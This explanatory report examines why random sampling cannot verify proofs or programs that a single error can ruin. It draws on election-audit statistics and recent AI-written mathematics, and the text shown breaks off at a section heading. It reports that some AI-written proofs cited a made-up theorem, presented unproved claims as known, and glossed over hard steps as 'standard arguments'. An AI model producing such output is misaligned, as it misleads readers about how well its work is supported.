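# Why sampling cannot verify proofs and programs that one error can ruin, and which AI outputs it can verify

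## How an election audit uses the margin, and why a margin of one means checking everything

Verification by sampling means judging a large body of work from a randomly chosen part of it. Factories use it to accept or refuse shipments, and election officials use it to confirm a winner without recounting every ballot. AI systems now write mathematical proofs and computer programs faster than people can read them, so checking only a random sample of that work is appealing too. Whether it can work depends on how many mistakes it takes to spoil the conclusion. A candidate with a comfortable lead still wins if the machines misread a few hundred ballots, but a single wrong sign may invalidate a proof, and a single bad line may break a program.

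A *unit* is the smallest piece that a checker examines: a ballot, a proof step, a line of code, a data point or a task. The *margin* is the smallest number, or share, of units that would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be wrong. A *margin of one* means that a single wrong unit can overturn the conclusion (people loosely call this "zero margin"). In a *full check*, the checker examines every unit.

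Statisticians have worked out in detail how the amount of checking depends on the margin, and they did it for elections.

### From a reported outcome to a confirmed one

A *risk-limiting audit* checks a random sample of ballots and expands to a full hand count if the evidence stays weak. It has a guaranteed minimum chance of correcting a wrong outcome. The *risk limit* is the largest allowed chance that a wrong outcome passes the audit. At a risk limit of 5%, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting the result if the reported winner did not win. Stark (2008) set out the first such procedure in *Conservative Statistical Post-Election Audits*. In *Doing More With Less*, Ek, Blom and colleagues (2026) count about fifteen US states that now mandate or authorize these audits.

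The audit starts from a reported outcome. The most efficient form, the ballot-comparison audit, also starts from a list of the machine's readings, one for each ballot card. The auditors do not trust this list, but they need it to be fixed before they draw the sample so that they can compare the paper with it.

An audit of this kind checks only the counting, so people relying on it still have to trust the paper ballots. Stark (2020) stresses in *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* that the guarantee holds only if a full hand count of the paper would show the true winners. Some voters mark their choices on a touchscreen that prints the ballot for them, and experiments have found that voters rarely check the printout. If the device printed the wrong name, even a flawless audit would not catch the error.

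Next the auditors draw cards at random, read each one by eye and compare it with the machine's reading. They start with the hypothesis that the reported outcome is wrong and test whether the sample gives strong enough evidence to reject it. This puts the burden of proof on the reported result because, as Stark explained in 2008, confirming the wrong winner is a worse mistake than counting some ballots unnecessarily.

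The test yields a p-value, which *Sharper p-Values For Stratified Election Audits*, by Higgins, Rivest and Stark, defines as the largest chance, over all the ways the outcome could be wrong, of finding as little error as the auditors found. If the p-value falls below the risk limit, the audit stops and the result stands. Until then, the auditors draw more cards. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they end up reading every card, which shows who won, and only this full count can overturn the reported result.

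### Why a bigger lead means a smaller sample

Election officials usually use "margin" to mean the difference in votes between the winner and the runner-up. This report calls that difference the lead, to distinguish it from the margin counted as a number of wrong units. Each vote for the loser that a machine misreads as a vote for the winner adds two to the lead, so in an ordinary two-candidate contest the margin is half the lead.

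Under what Aslam, Popa and Rivest call the Rule of Three in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, the sample should be large enough to contain three bad units on average if the outcome were wrong. The chance of finding none would then be about e^(−3), or 5%. The sample size therefore needs to be roughly 3 divided by the margin, or 6 divided by the lead, with both expressed as shares of all units.

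*Stylish Risk-Limiting Audits in Practice* (Glazer, Spertus and Stark, 2023) works through the 2022 contest for a full US Senate term, using data from Orange County, California, and treating the county as the whole electorate. The winner led by 0.97% of the 994,227 cards, so the outcome could be wrong only if at least about 4,800 cards were misread. The Rule of Three gives a sample of about 619 cards. The paper's software, which uses a more elaborate test, gives 626 cards at a risk limit of 5%, or fewer than one card in 1,500, provided the machine's readings turn out to be accurate.

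The constant in the numerator depends on the risk limit, the statistical test and how many harmless discrepancies the auditors plan for. In the planning figures in *Adaptive Risk-Limiting Comparison Audits* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2024), it is nearer 11 than 6, but the sample still halves when the lead doubles, from 548 ballots for a lead of 2% to 274 for a lead of 4%. Audits that only poll the paper, without a machine reading for each ballot, need much larger samples in close contests, because their sample size grows with the square of one over the lead.

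The total number of ballots hardly affects how many must be checked. In simulations by Ek and colleagues, a margin of 1% of the units required checking 312 ballots on average when the machine had made no mistakes, whether the contest had 50,000 ballots or 100,000. The ballot-comparison form of *rlacalc*, an online calculator for planning audits, has no field for the number of ballots. Machine errors do increase the sample: when 1% of the readings were wrong, a rate equal to the margin, the average in the 100,000-ballot simulations rose to 95,137. The audit of Ek and colleagues counts every mismatch against the outcome, even one that hurt the winner, so other designs would sometimes stop sooner.

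A very close contest can require checking nearly every card. For a 2022 school board race in Fountain Valley with a lead of 0.03%, Glazer and colleagues put the sample at 21,772 of 23,512 cards. In Orange County's 2020 election, Lauren Barnes and Gail Lyons, candidates for the governing board of the Brea Olinda Unified School District, were reported tied at 1,805 votes each. One misread card would have been enough to break the tie, so the margin was one. The only possible audit was a count of all 4,164 cards that contained the contest. Without a record of which cards those were, the auditors would have had to go through all 3,094,308 cards in the county to find them.

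So no fixed percentage is the right amount to check. California law has long required a hand count of 1% of precincts, regardless of the margin. Stark called this a reasonable check for gross malfunction but pointed out that no fixed percentage below 100 gives high confidence in every contest.

The margin can also be much smaller than the final tally suggests. Ek and colleagues construct a ranked-choice election with 60 ballots, in which the last-placed candidate drops out each round and those ballots pass to their next choice. Cal goes out first with 9 votes, Bob goes out next, and Dee beats Ali in the final round by 30 to 26. The lead of four suggests that two ballots would have to be wrong to change the result. But Bob was only one vote ahead of Cal in the first round. If one of Bob's ballots were changed to a ballot for Cal, Bob would drop out first. His ballots would go to Cal, leaving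 Dee in last place, and Dee's ballots would then give Ali a 41 to 19 win. The margin is therefore one ballot. It depends on the steps from the units to the conclusion, and a proof consists almost entirely of such steps.

### The chance that a sample misses everything

Suppose a body of work has N units, and its conclusion can be wrong only if at least m of them are wrong. A checker examines n different units chosen at random. If the conclusion is wrong, how likely is the checker to find no errors?

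The hardest case has exactly m wrong units, since any more would only be easier to find. Write C(N, n) for the number of ways to choose n things out of N. All of these samples are equally likely. The ones that miss every error consist entirely of sound units, of which there are N − m, so there are C(N − m, n) of them. Hence

chance of finding no error = C(N − m, n) / C(N, n).

Aslam and colleagues use this formula for precincts and note that it was already known from earlier work on audits. Because the sample is drawn at random, the formula works wherever the errors are, even if somebody placed them on purpose, as long as that person could not foresee the sample.

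The table below applies the formula to a work of 1,000 units with a risk limit of 5%. The last column shows how well a sample of 29 units, which is enough in the first row, works as the margin shrinks.

| Margin (wrong units needed) | As a share of all units | Units to examine | Chance that 29 units miss every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 29 | 4.5% |
| 50 | 5% | 57 | 22% |
| 10 | 1% | 258 | 74% |
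| 5 | 0.5% | 450 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 777 | 94% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 950 | 97% |

Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, estimated the sample size as N(1 − e^(−3/m)), a formula simple enough for a pocket calculator. For these 1,000 units, it gives about 30, 259 and 950 at margins of 100, 10 and 1, close to the values in the third column.

With m = 1 the exact formula collapses. Writing out the factorials,

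C(N − 1, n) / C(N, n) = (N − n) / N = 1 − n/N.

An audit misses a single wrong unit exactly when that unit is among those left unchecked. If you check half the units, you miss the error half the time. Reducing that risk to 5% means checking 95% of the units, reducing it to 1% means checking 99%, and being certain means checking them all.

Sampling works so well further up the table because a wrong conclusion passes only if the sample misses all m wrong units. Each has a chance of 1 − n/N of being missed, and Aslam and colleagues prove that the chance of missing them all is never more than (1 − n/N)^m. In a set of 500 units with a margin of 10, raising confidence from 95% to 99% increases the sample from 129 to 183, still little more than a third of the whole. With a margin of one, the exponent is 1, so each further percentage point of confidence requires checking another 1% of the units,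 and the sample grows from 475 to 495.

If the margin is a fixed share of the units, a work ten times as long needs a sample of about the same size, but if the margin stays at one, the sample must be ten times as large. It grows from 950 lines of a 1,000-line program to 9,500 lines of a 10,000-line program.

A risk limit is the chance that a wrong conclusion passes, not the chance that the conclusion is wrong. A partial check can be worth something even at a margin of one. Suppose one in five proofs from some source contains a single wrong step that ruins it. A reader who examines a random half of the steps and finds nothing should lower the chance of an error from 20% to about 11%. That is a real gain, but the reader's confidence still comes far more from the source's record, which somebody had to establish by other means, than from the check.

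### When the checker can overlook an error

The analysis so far assumes that the checker recognizes every wrong unit it examines. Aslam and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. Stark treats the hand count as the truth, but acknowledges that people miscount and that officials usually repeat a hand count that disagrees with the machine.

Suppose instead that the checker notices each error with probability d. With a margin of one, even a full check leaves a risk of 1 − d. A reader who checks every line and catches nine errors in ten will still pass a ruined proof one time in ten, which is double the usual risk limit of 5%. Checking only n of the N lines, chosen at random, raises the risk to 1 − d·n/N.

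When m errors must all slip past, the risk after a full check is about (1 − d)^m. For the same reader, the risk is 1% with a margin of two and one in ten billion with a margin of ten. This estimate assumes that the reader's lapses are independent. If all ten errors are of a kind this reader never notices, the true risk is far higher.

Elections can therefore tolerate some errors in reading ballots when the margin is wide. Aslam and colleagues cite recounts in New Hampshire in which hand and machine counts typically differed by 0.5% to 1%. A difference of that size hardly matters in a contest decided by 10% of the vote, but it can change the result of one decided by a single card. The same problem applies to a proof that one wrong step can ruin. Even a checker who reads every step can misread the one that matters, so the accuracy of the reading still limits how reliable the result is.

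### The argument, premise by premise

Proofs and programs also differ from ballots in a way that the formula does not capture. Aslam and colleagues assume that a checker can test each object independently of the others. This is true of ballots, since an auditor only has to compare each card with the machine's reading. But a proof step is correct only relative to the definitions and results before it. Someone who draws step 400 at random may have to read many of the earlier steps just to understand it, so checking 5% of the steps can take much more than 5% of the effort. The mistake may also be something missing, such as a case that the author forgot, and then there is no wrong step to draw. A line of code is also hard to check in isolation, since it may be harmless or disastrous depending on what the rest of the program passes to it.

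Leaving that difficulty aside, and granting a perfect checker, the case against sampling rests on four premises.

1. **The conclusion needs every unit.** The margin is one, so any wrong unit is a *fatal error*, meaning one that leaves the conclusion false or without support. The premise fails where mistakes are *repairable errors*, which someone can correct without giving up the conclusion, or where the work contains *redundancy*, extra structure that lets the conclusion stand, or an error show, when one unit is wrong.
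2. **The checker examines units at random.** The checker has no idea which steps are the likely culprits. An experienced referee who goes straight to the suspicious lemma is not doing this, and the formula does not describe that referee's chances.
3. **An error stays where it is.** A wrong unit shows only when the checker looks at that very unit. If it also produced absurd consequences elsewhere, a sample could catch it there.
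4. **The checker works alone.** Nobody else is searching for the error or has a reason to point it out. Where rivals do the searching, there are audits whose sample does not depend on the margin.

If all four conditions hold, checking n of N units misses a fatal error with probability 1 − n/N, so a 5% risk limit means examining 95% of the work.

The first premise is the hardest to settle for a given proof or program. In an election, auditors can usually calculate the margin. Where the calculation is too hard, as it can be under elaborate voting rules, Ek and colleagues show that a lower bound is enough. If at least 161 ballots would have to be wrong to change the result, auditors can safely plan for 161, even if the true figure is higher. For most proofs nobody has a comparable calculation, and the only lower bound available without further work is one. A proof may well be able to withstand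 one error, but a checker has to show how many it can withstand before relying on a smaller sample.

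## AI-written proofs lost to one sign error: OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026

A single sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had set an unreleased AI model to work on unsolved research problems, and on 6 October it posted 722 of the resulting manuscripts in a public repository. It withdrew the three within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

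### What OpenAI released

The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results, with about two papers per group on average. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The company published the results it judged significant enough, described them as raw research data, and warned that some might contain errors.

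Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that about 42% of the main results came with a version written in Lean. Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The rest had no such check, so a mathematician has to read them.

Mathematicians made slow progress at first in reading the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae (2026). Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

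### One wrong sign, three withdrawals

The sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, with it, a construction that two dependent papers used, Retraction Watch reports. With the letters A, B and C for the three manuscripts, the dependency looks like this:

```
              wrong sign
                  |
                  v
       argument in manuscript A
                  |
                  v
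             construction
              /        \
             v          v
     manuscript B    manuscript C
```

A sign error can do this much damage because a sign often decides the direction of an inequality. If a proof needs a quantity to be positive and it is actually negative, the conclusions that depend on it are unsupported. A construction is a recipe for a mathematical object with certain properties. Later papers assume that the object exists and has those properties, then prove further results about it. If the argument for those properties fails, the later papers describe an object that may not exist, even if every step in them is correct.

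This makes a "full check" harder to define than it was for ballots. Suppose A and B have 200 steps each. A reader who checks all 200 steps of B but takes the construction on trust will always miss the error, because B rests on 400 steps and the error is in the 200 they didn't check. To check a proof in full, someone must also check everything it borrows, or have good reason to trust what they don't check.

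The same dependency can save work. A reader who finds the error in A has found the problem with all three manuscripts, so it makes sense to check first the results that others build on. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised to see one error spread through three manuscripts, and that he expected people to find more errors.

### Fatal and repairable errors in the record

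Along with the three withdrawals, OpenAI announced revisions to 14 other manuscripts. This split does not exactly match the split between fatal and repairable errors.

One error led to all three withdrawals because it left the conclusions without support. The notices on the withdrawn manuscripts explain the error, which OpenAI calls a gap. A gap in a proof does not make the theorem false, and somebody may yet prove the same results another way.

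OpenAI described the fourteen revisions as proof repairs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and one correction to an obsolete citation. Repairing a proof or updating a citation leaves the theorem unchanged. If the theorem was false as first printed, however, a corrected statement replaces the original conclusion with a similar one. A clearer hypothesis may only spell out what every specialist would have assumed, or it may restrict the theorem to fewer cases. According to an article in The Conversation cited by Infobae, some of the corrected manuscripts had contained faults that invalidated their conclusions. So some of the fourteen probably belong with the fatal errors, at least when judging whether the claim of 6 October was right.

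The seventeen manuscripts make up 2.4% of the 722 released, but that percentage is not an estimate of the error rate, because nobody has examined all 722 with equal care. If the people who found these problems had read only 50 manuscripts, about a third of the ones they read would have needed changing.

The reports disagree on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the discovery to an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. A company working systematically through its own files would eventually produce a usable error rate, but a few specialists checking the papers that interest them would not.

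According to Infobae, Dan Roberts, a head of research at OpenAI, wrote that the company would keep updating the repository with any corrections it finds. The count of three withdrawals may therefore rise. A low count may mean there are few fatal errors, or that few people have read closely enough to find them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean version.

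### A reversed condition and its repair

Two months earlier, a mistake of much the same size had done far less harm. At the start of August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems, which it presented in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People at the company prepared the manuscripts with the help of the model that had found the arguments, and the model then wrote each proof in Lean. Quartz (2026) describes a document of 249 pages and Lean files with no unproved steps. Later that month an audit of one lemma in the document found a condition that was the wrong way round, and supplied a repair. (A lemma is an intermediate result that a longer proof relies on.)

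One of the ten results concerns parallel repetition, in which two players try to win many copies of a game at once. *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (2026), a separate paper, contains a lemma that shows how much can depend on the direction of a condition. Let p be a lower bound on the players' chance of winning every copy, and let ε be a small number such as 10%. By the lemma, there is a small set S of copies such that, if the players have won all the copies in S, their chance of winning any given copy is at least 1 − ε.

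The proof builds S step by step:

1. Start with S empty.
2. Look for a copy outside S that the players would win with a chance *below* 1 − ε, given that they have won everything in S. If there is one, add it.
3. Repeat until no such copy is left.

At that point every copy meets the promise, because any copy that failed it would have gone into S. The set also stays small. Each addition multiplies the chance of winning everything in S by less than 1 − ε, yet that chance can never fall below p, since winning every copy includes winning those in S. After k additions, therefore, p < (1 − ε)^k, which gives

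k < log(1/p) / (−log(1 − ε)).

With p = 1% and ε = 10%, S has at most 43 members, whether the players face a hundred copies or a million.

If the condition in the second step were reversed, the procedure would add copies with a chance of *at least* 1 − ε. Adding a copy that the players are certain to win would not lower the probability, so nothing would keep S small. The procedure would also stop at the wrong point, when every copy outside S had a chance of success below 1 − ε. This one error would invalidate both halves of the proof, though the lemma would still be true. A specialist who knew what the lemma was for would see that the procedure was collecting the wrong copies and would correct the inequality.

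The size of an error on the page is therefore a poor guide to its consequences. OpenAI lost three manuscripts to the wrong sign in October, whereas the reversed condition in August could be repaired. The Lean files gave separate evidence for the August theorems, but Lean checks only the version of a proof written in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the Lean version of a later OpenAI proof, on the Navier-Stokes equations, does not match the printed paper.

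### First Proof: what happens when referees read every answer

Measuring how often a gap invalidates a proof requires a set of AI-written proofs that experts have read in full. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, produced such a set in 2026. Its problems come from the contributors' own research, and each already had an unpublished proof.

The organizers released the first batch of ten problems in February but did not grade the answers. OpenAI tried all ten and judged at least five of its attempts likely to be correct (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). It had at first thought its answer to problem 2 was also likely correct, but decided it was wrong after reading the organizers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

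For the second batch, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the tests themselves. They gave ten new problems to four AI systems: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems built on commercial models. Each system had 24 hours and no further human help, and answers were limited to 12 pages. A technical fault left one answer missing, so there were 39 to grade. Thirty specialists refereed the answers, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them. The editors then gave each answer a single verdict. The totals are as follows.

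| Verdict | Meaning | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only disagreements about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to address | 3 |
| Rejected | A strategy that is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

The first two verdicts counted as passes, so 17 of the 39 answers passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer.

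When referees were unsure whether a gap was minor or major, the editors told them to call it minor only if they would trust a mathematician from the field to fix it without anyone needing to review the fix. This test is stricter and more useful than asking whether somebody could probably fix the gap, because a fix that needs its own referee is a new piece of proof.

Most of the complaints behind the twelve minor revisions concerned missing citations or poor writing, not gaps in the proofs. The editors had told the referees to rate a correct and comprehensible solution no lower than "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. One answer to problem 2 contained an unclear step, which turned out to follow from a formula in linear algebra textbooks.

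Many of the nineteen rejected answers never came near a proof. Some admitted to being partial, some proved a weaker theorem, and a few tried to prove the opposite of the true result. But judging by the editors' summaries, about six had the outline of a complete proof and failed at one or two steps that the whole argument depended on. These six are the closest match to the margin of one. In three more answers, marked for major revisions, the approach looked workable but needed serious effort. A referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix one of them.

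Three answers that made the same kind of mistake, citing a source for something the source does not contain, had quite different fates:

- **An answer to problem 2** credited a smooth surface to a 1930s paper whose surface is not smooth enough. A 1977 paper contains a suitable one, so the author only had to change the reference. The editors asked for minor revisions.
- **An answer to problem 8** presented a crucial claim as known. The referees thought that the claim was probably true, but nobody had proved it, and proving it would take substantial work. They debated between major revisions and rejection, and the editors rejected the answer.
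- **An answer to problem 5** cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only *almost everywhere*, meaning that there may be exceptions in a set too small to measure. The answer itself had called the stronger version the key point. The editors rejected it.

A paper that somebody else had written almost fifty years earlier saved the first answer. Such redundancy lies in the literature, outside the proof, so a checker cannot count on it without knowing the field. The answer to problem 5 was rejected although its conclusion was right, as another system showed with a valid proof. The error in the rejected answer still mattered, even to a reader interested only in whether the theorem is true, because the flawed proof gave no reason to believe the theorem.

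The referees also noticed that AI-written answers tended to treat routine parts in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest steps, sometimes with a remark that a claim follows from "standard arguments". This makes checking a random sample of steps less effective. If a proof has 50 steps and one fatal error, a random sample of 25 steps will include the error half the time. If the model adds 150 steps of correct routine detail, a sample of 25 will include it only one time in eight. The added detail doesn't hinder an expert who goes straight to the phrase "standard arguments". All three referees of one answer to problem 4 spotted that the theorem it relied on was made up.

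These figures are a limited guide to other AI-written proofs, because the organizers chose problems that earlier models had failed to solve and the systems were those on public sale in May 2026. The line between passing and failing was also somewhat murky, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, which therefore gives the best system's score as "six or seven" out of ten.

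### What it takes to read 1,147 pages

The First Proof referees reviewed the answers intensively for two days, while a journal typically takes half a year or more to review a proof, according to Scientific American. Even if every answer had filled its 12 pages and had three readers, each referee would have read about 23 pages a day.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Proving this is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The proof runs to 1,147 pages, almost a hundred times the length of the longest answer First Proof allowed, and OpenAI has not released it. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists holds the proof and has said that its members want to be convinced the proof is correct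 before they release it.

At the First Proof pace, one person would need about 49 working days to read it once. That figure is optimistic because the First Proof answers were short and self-contained, whereas the later pages of a long proof depend on the earlier ones. For the same reason, the five cannot simply take 230 pages each. Reading a random sample of pages would not help much either. If the proof has one fatal error on one page, a reader who reads 1,000 random pages has a 13% chance of missing it, and lowering that chance to 5% takes 1,090 pages.

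A longer proof also has to be written more carefully. A 12-page proof has a 95% chance of containing no fatal error if its author makes about one such error per 230 pages. A 1,147-page proof has the same chance only if its author makes about one per 22,000 pages, assuming errors occur independently across pages. The committee would have to read with similar care, and as long as it keeps the manuscript to itself, no one else can look for the mistake.

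## Proofs that survived their errors: Wiles, Kempe and the view that mathematics is robust

Any proof of 1,147 pages is likely to contain mistakes, and many mathematicians would not find that alarming. Published proofs often contain errors, but authors correct a misstated lemma or find a way round a gap, and the theorem usually stands. If so, many proofs have a margin well above one, and the case against sampling overstates how much of a proof somebody has to check. Two famous proofs, of Fermat's Last Theorem and the four-colour theorem, seem to support this view, because each failed at a single point and yet the theorem turned out to be true.

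### The gap in Wiles's proof

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles, a professor at Princeton, announced a proof in June 1993, in three lectures at Cambridge. The argument ran as follows:

1. Suppose that a solution exists. Gerhard Frey had shown how to build an unusual curve from it, of the type called elliptic.
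2. Ken Ribet had proved that Frey's curve could not be *modular*, which roughly means that no function from a certain highly symmetric family matches it.
3. Wiles set out to prove that every curve in a large class, including Frey's, is modular. Frey's curve therefore cannot exist, and neither can the solution.

The gap was in the third part. Wiles needed an upper limit on the size of a certain algebraic object, and the construction meant to provide it did not work. He tried small repairs and then larger ones, eventually with his former student Richard Taylor. In September 1994 he realized that an approach he had abandoned years earlier would work, and the complete proof appeared in 1995.

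Granville (2023), who attended Wiles's lectures, describes them in *Accepted proofs*. The experts expected some details to change but trusted the plan, which did survive. The first two parts needed no changes. But for more than a year nobody had a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Granville adds that the repair took a deeper understanding than the original argument.

### Kempe's proof and Heawood's map

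The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof in 1879. He used the fact that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. He removed that region, coloured the rest of the map, and put the region back. If its neighbours used only three colours, it got the fourth. If they used all four, he had to recolour part of the map to free one.

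Suppose that the region has four neighbours, which are red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. Start at the red neighbour and collect every region that you can reach by crossing only red and green regions. This set is now called a Kempe chain, and swapping red and green throughout the chain never creates a clash. There are two possibilities:

- **The chain misses the green neighbour.** The swap turns the red neighbour green, and red becomes free.
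- **The chain reaches the green neighbour.** Together with the region in the middle, the chain forms a ring that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. A blue-yellow chain that starts at the blue neighbour cannot cross the ring, so swapping that chain frees blue.

When a region's five neighbours use all four colours, one colour appears twice, and freeing it for the region may take two swaps. Kempe made both swaps at once. In 1890 Percy Heawood produced a map on which either swap works alone but the two together give adjacent regions the same colour, because the first swap changes the chains that the second relies on.

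Heawood's map needs only four colours, so it was a counterexample to Kempe's argument and not to the theorem. Heawood also showed that Kempe's method proves a weaker result, that five colours are enough for every map. With five colours available, the only difficult case is a region whose five neighbours all have different colours, and a single swap always deals with it.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, 86 years after Heawood's paper. They followed Kempe's broad plan of taking a smallest possible counterexample and showing that it could be made smaller still, but they had to handle 1,478 configurations by computer. Granville has heard that readers found quite a few mistakes in their proof. Each was fairly easy to fix, but there were so many that few specialists trusted the details. Four graph theorists published a cleaner version with 633 configurations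 in 1996, and Georges Gonthier later verified it with a proof assistant.

### A broken proof and a false theorem

In both cases the proof was flawed but the theorem was true. This looks like an election in which the machines miscounted but the right candidate won. An election like that can pass a risk-limiting audit, which tests the outcome rather than the exact count. By the same standard, a check on mathematics should test only whether the theorem is true.

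The comparison fails because auditors have the paper ballots, which show who won however badly the machines counted. A theorem about infinitely many maps has no such independent record. After 1890 nobody could establish that four colours were enough by colouring maps, because however many they coloured, infinitely many would remain. Without its proof, the theorem went back to being a conjecture. Kempe's proof of 1879 and Wiles's of 1993 each had a margin of one, because a single error was enough to leave a reader who had no other evidence without support for the theorem.

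Kempe's proof also shows that the margin depends on what you claim. His mistake invalidated his proof of the four-colour theorem, but his method still proves the five-colour theorem. Similarly, finding a few hundred misread ballots can disprove the claim that a candidate won by ten points without casting doubt on who won.

These two cases are also famous partly because the theorems were true. Other published results did not survive their errors. Granville describes the case of Daniel Biss, who published in leading journals in the early 2000s. A mistake in one proposition invalidated the main result of a paper in *Annals of Mathematics*, a result experts had found plausible. Another mathematician found a counterexample to work that Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medalist, had published with Mikhail Kapranov, and Voevodsky took 15 years to accept that they had been wrong.

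A false theorem can still be valuable. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) give the example of Henri Poincaré, who wrongly claimed that a certain test distinguishes the three-dimensional sphere from all other spaces. Investigating this mistake led him to the Poincaré conjecture, and work on it and related conjectures led to several Fields Medals. But Weatherall and Wolfson accept that an incorrect proof cannot justify a claim by itself. Although it may help others find the truth later, it doesn't help someone deciding today whether to rely on the theorem.

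### Why long proofs ought to fail

The survival of so many theorems is still surprising. Suppose that a proof has 1,000 steps and that each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%.

If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a proof of 10,000 steps has about a 0.005% chance of being entirely correct. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, trace this argument to David Hume and note that at this error rate a proof of more than about 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error. By the same arithmetic, a reader who misjudges one step in a hundred has a 37% chance of judging every step correctly in a proof of 100 steps, and less than a 2% chance in a proof of 400.

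Avigad (2019), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, takes this as a problem for what philosophers call the standard view. On that view, an ordinary proof is correct if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a *formal derivation*, a list of statements in which each one follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Even a simple result about whole numbers can need thousands of such statements, and one bad inference means the list is not a derivation. A journal article leaves out nearly all of these statements, so Avigad asks how it can be good evidence that a flawless list exists.

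Avigad answers that an article can contain errors as long as it makes it very likely that some derivation exists. A true theorem has many derivations. He compares a proof to a plan for travelling from New York to San Francisco. You can judge that the plan will work without knowing how many pedestrians you will pass on the way to the gate, and if you miss your flight, you may be able to take a later one. He describes three ways mathematicians give their proofs this kind of robustness.

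**They isolate the critical information.** Every whole number factors into primes in essentially one way. The same is true of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi in which a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The usual proof for whole numbers relies on division with a remainder smaller than the divisor. The Gaussian integers have a similar division, with a different measure of size, so most of the old proof carries over. A reader who knows the old proof can concentrate on the differences. If only 20 of the 1,000 steps are new and the other 980 are safe, the chance that everything is right rises from 37% to 98%.

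**They make errors easier to detect.** Avigad recalls a talk in which Jonathan Borwein showed a computer algebra system giving a negative answer for a sum with no negative terms. Borwein considered this a good feature, since nobody would believe such an answer. Mathematicians get a similar benefit by stating a lemma as generally as they can. A general claim is riskier than a cautious one, but easier to test against examples, and a single counterexample shows that something is wrong.

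Redundancy makes a result more robust. If there are three ways to reach a result and each has a 25% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 64, provided they fail independently. Dividing a proof into self-contained lemmas also helps, because an author can often replace the proof of one lemma without changing anything else, much as Wiles kept most of his plan.

The second strategy contradicts the premise that an error stays where it is, and Granville gives an example. In 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yıldırım announced a breakthrough on the gaps between prime numbers. They only sketched some technical lemmas, which resembled known results, and experts believed them. Granville and Kannan Soundararajan then pushed the method further and found that it implied infinitely many pairs of primes at most 16 apart. This seemed too good to be true, so they traced it back to one of the lemmas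 and found a counterexample. Goldston and Yıldırım later found a correct version with János Pintz. In Granville's experience, errors in important published results usually come to light when somebody uses the result and gets something implausible, not when a reader checks the details more carefully.

This is good for mathematics but doesn't much help someone who checks a proof by sampling random steps. Granville and Soundararajan found the error by using the result in new research. A sampler would have had to draw the bad lemma and then notice a failure that occurs only in high dimensions.

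### Larvor's criticism

In *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, Larvor (2022) praises Avigad's list of strategies but denies that it supports the standard view. The strategies help people write sound proofs for other people, and none refers to formal derivations. Someone who thinks formal derivations have nothing to do with the correctness of ordinary proofs could adopt the whole list. Most of the advice would also suit a lawyer or a historian, who should break a case into well-tested parts and find several arguments for the same conclusion. So the list cannot fully explain why mathematics is so much more reliable than law or history.

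Larvor also thinks that Avigad wavers over what an ordinary proof is. Avigad treats a proof as a shortened derivation when he compares it to compressed data, but as something a reader has to understand when he compares judging it to following the plot of *Pride and Prejudice*. Larvor gives an example of the second kind, a proof that on any two potatoes you can draw a loop on each skin so that the loops have exactly the same size and shape. If you imagine pushing one potato partly into the other, the line where the skins meet is a loop that lies on both.

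This dispute affects sampling because a sampler needs to know what the units are. If a proof is a compressed derivation, the units are its inferences, most of which are not on the page. One bad inference makes the derivation worthless. If a proof is an idea that the reader has to grasp, it may survive many slips in the writing, but it is unclear what the units are. The potato proof has one step or several, depending on how much you spell out, and checking a random 5% of it would not be useful.

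### How belief spreads through a network

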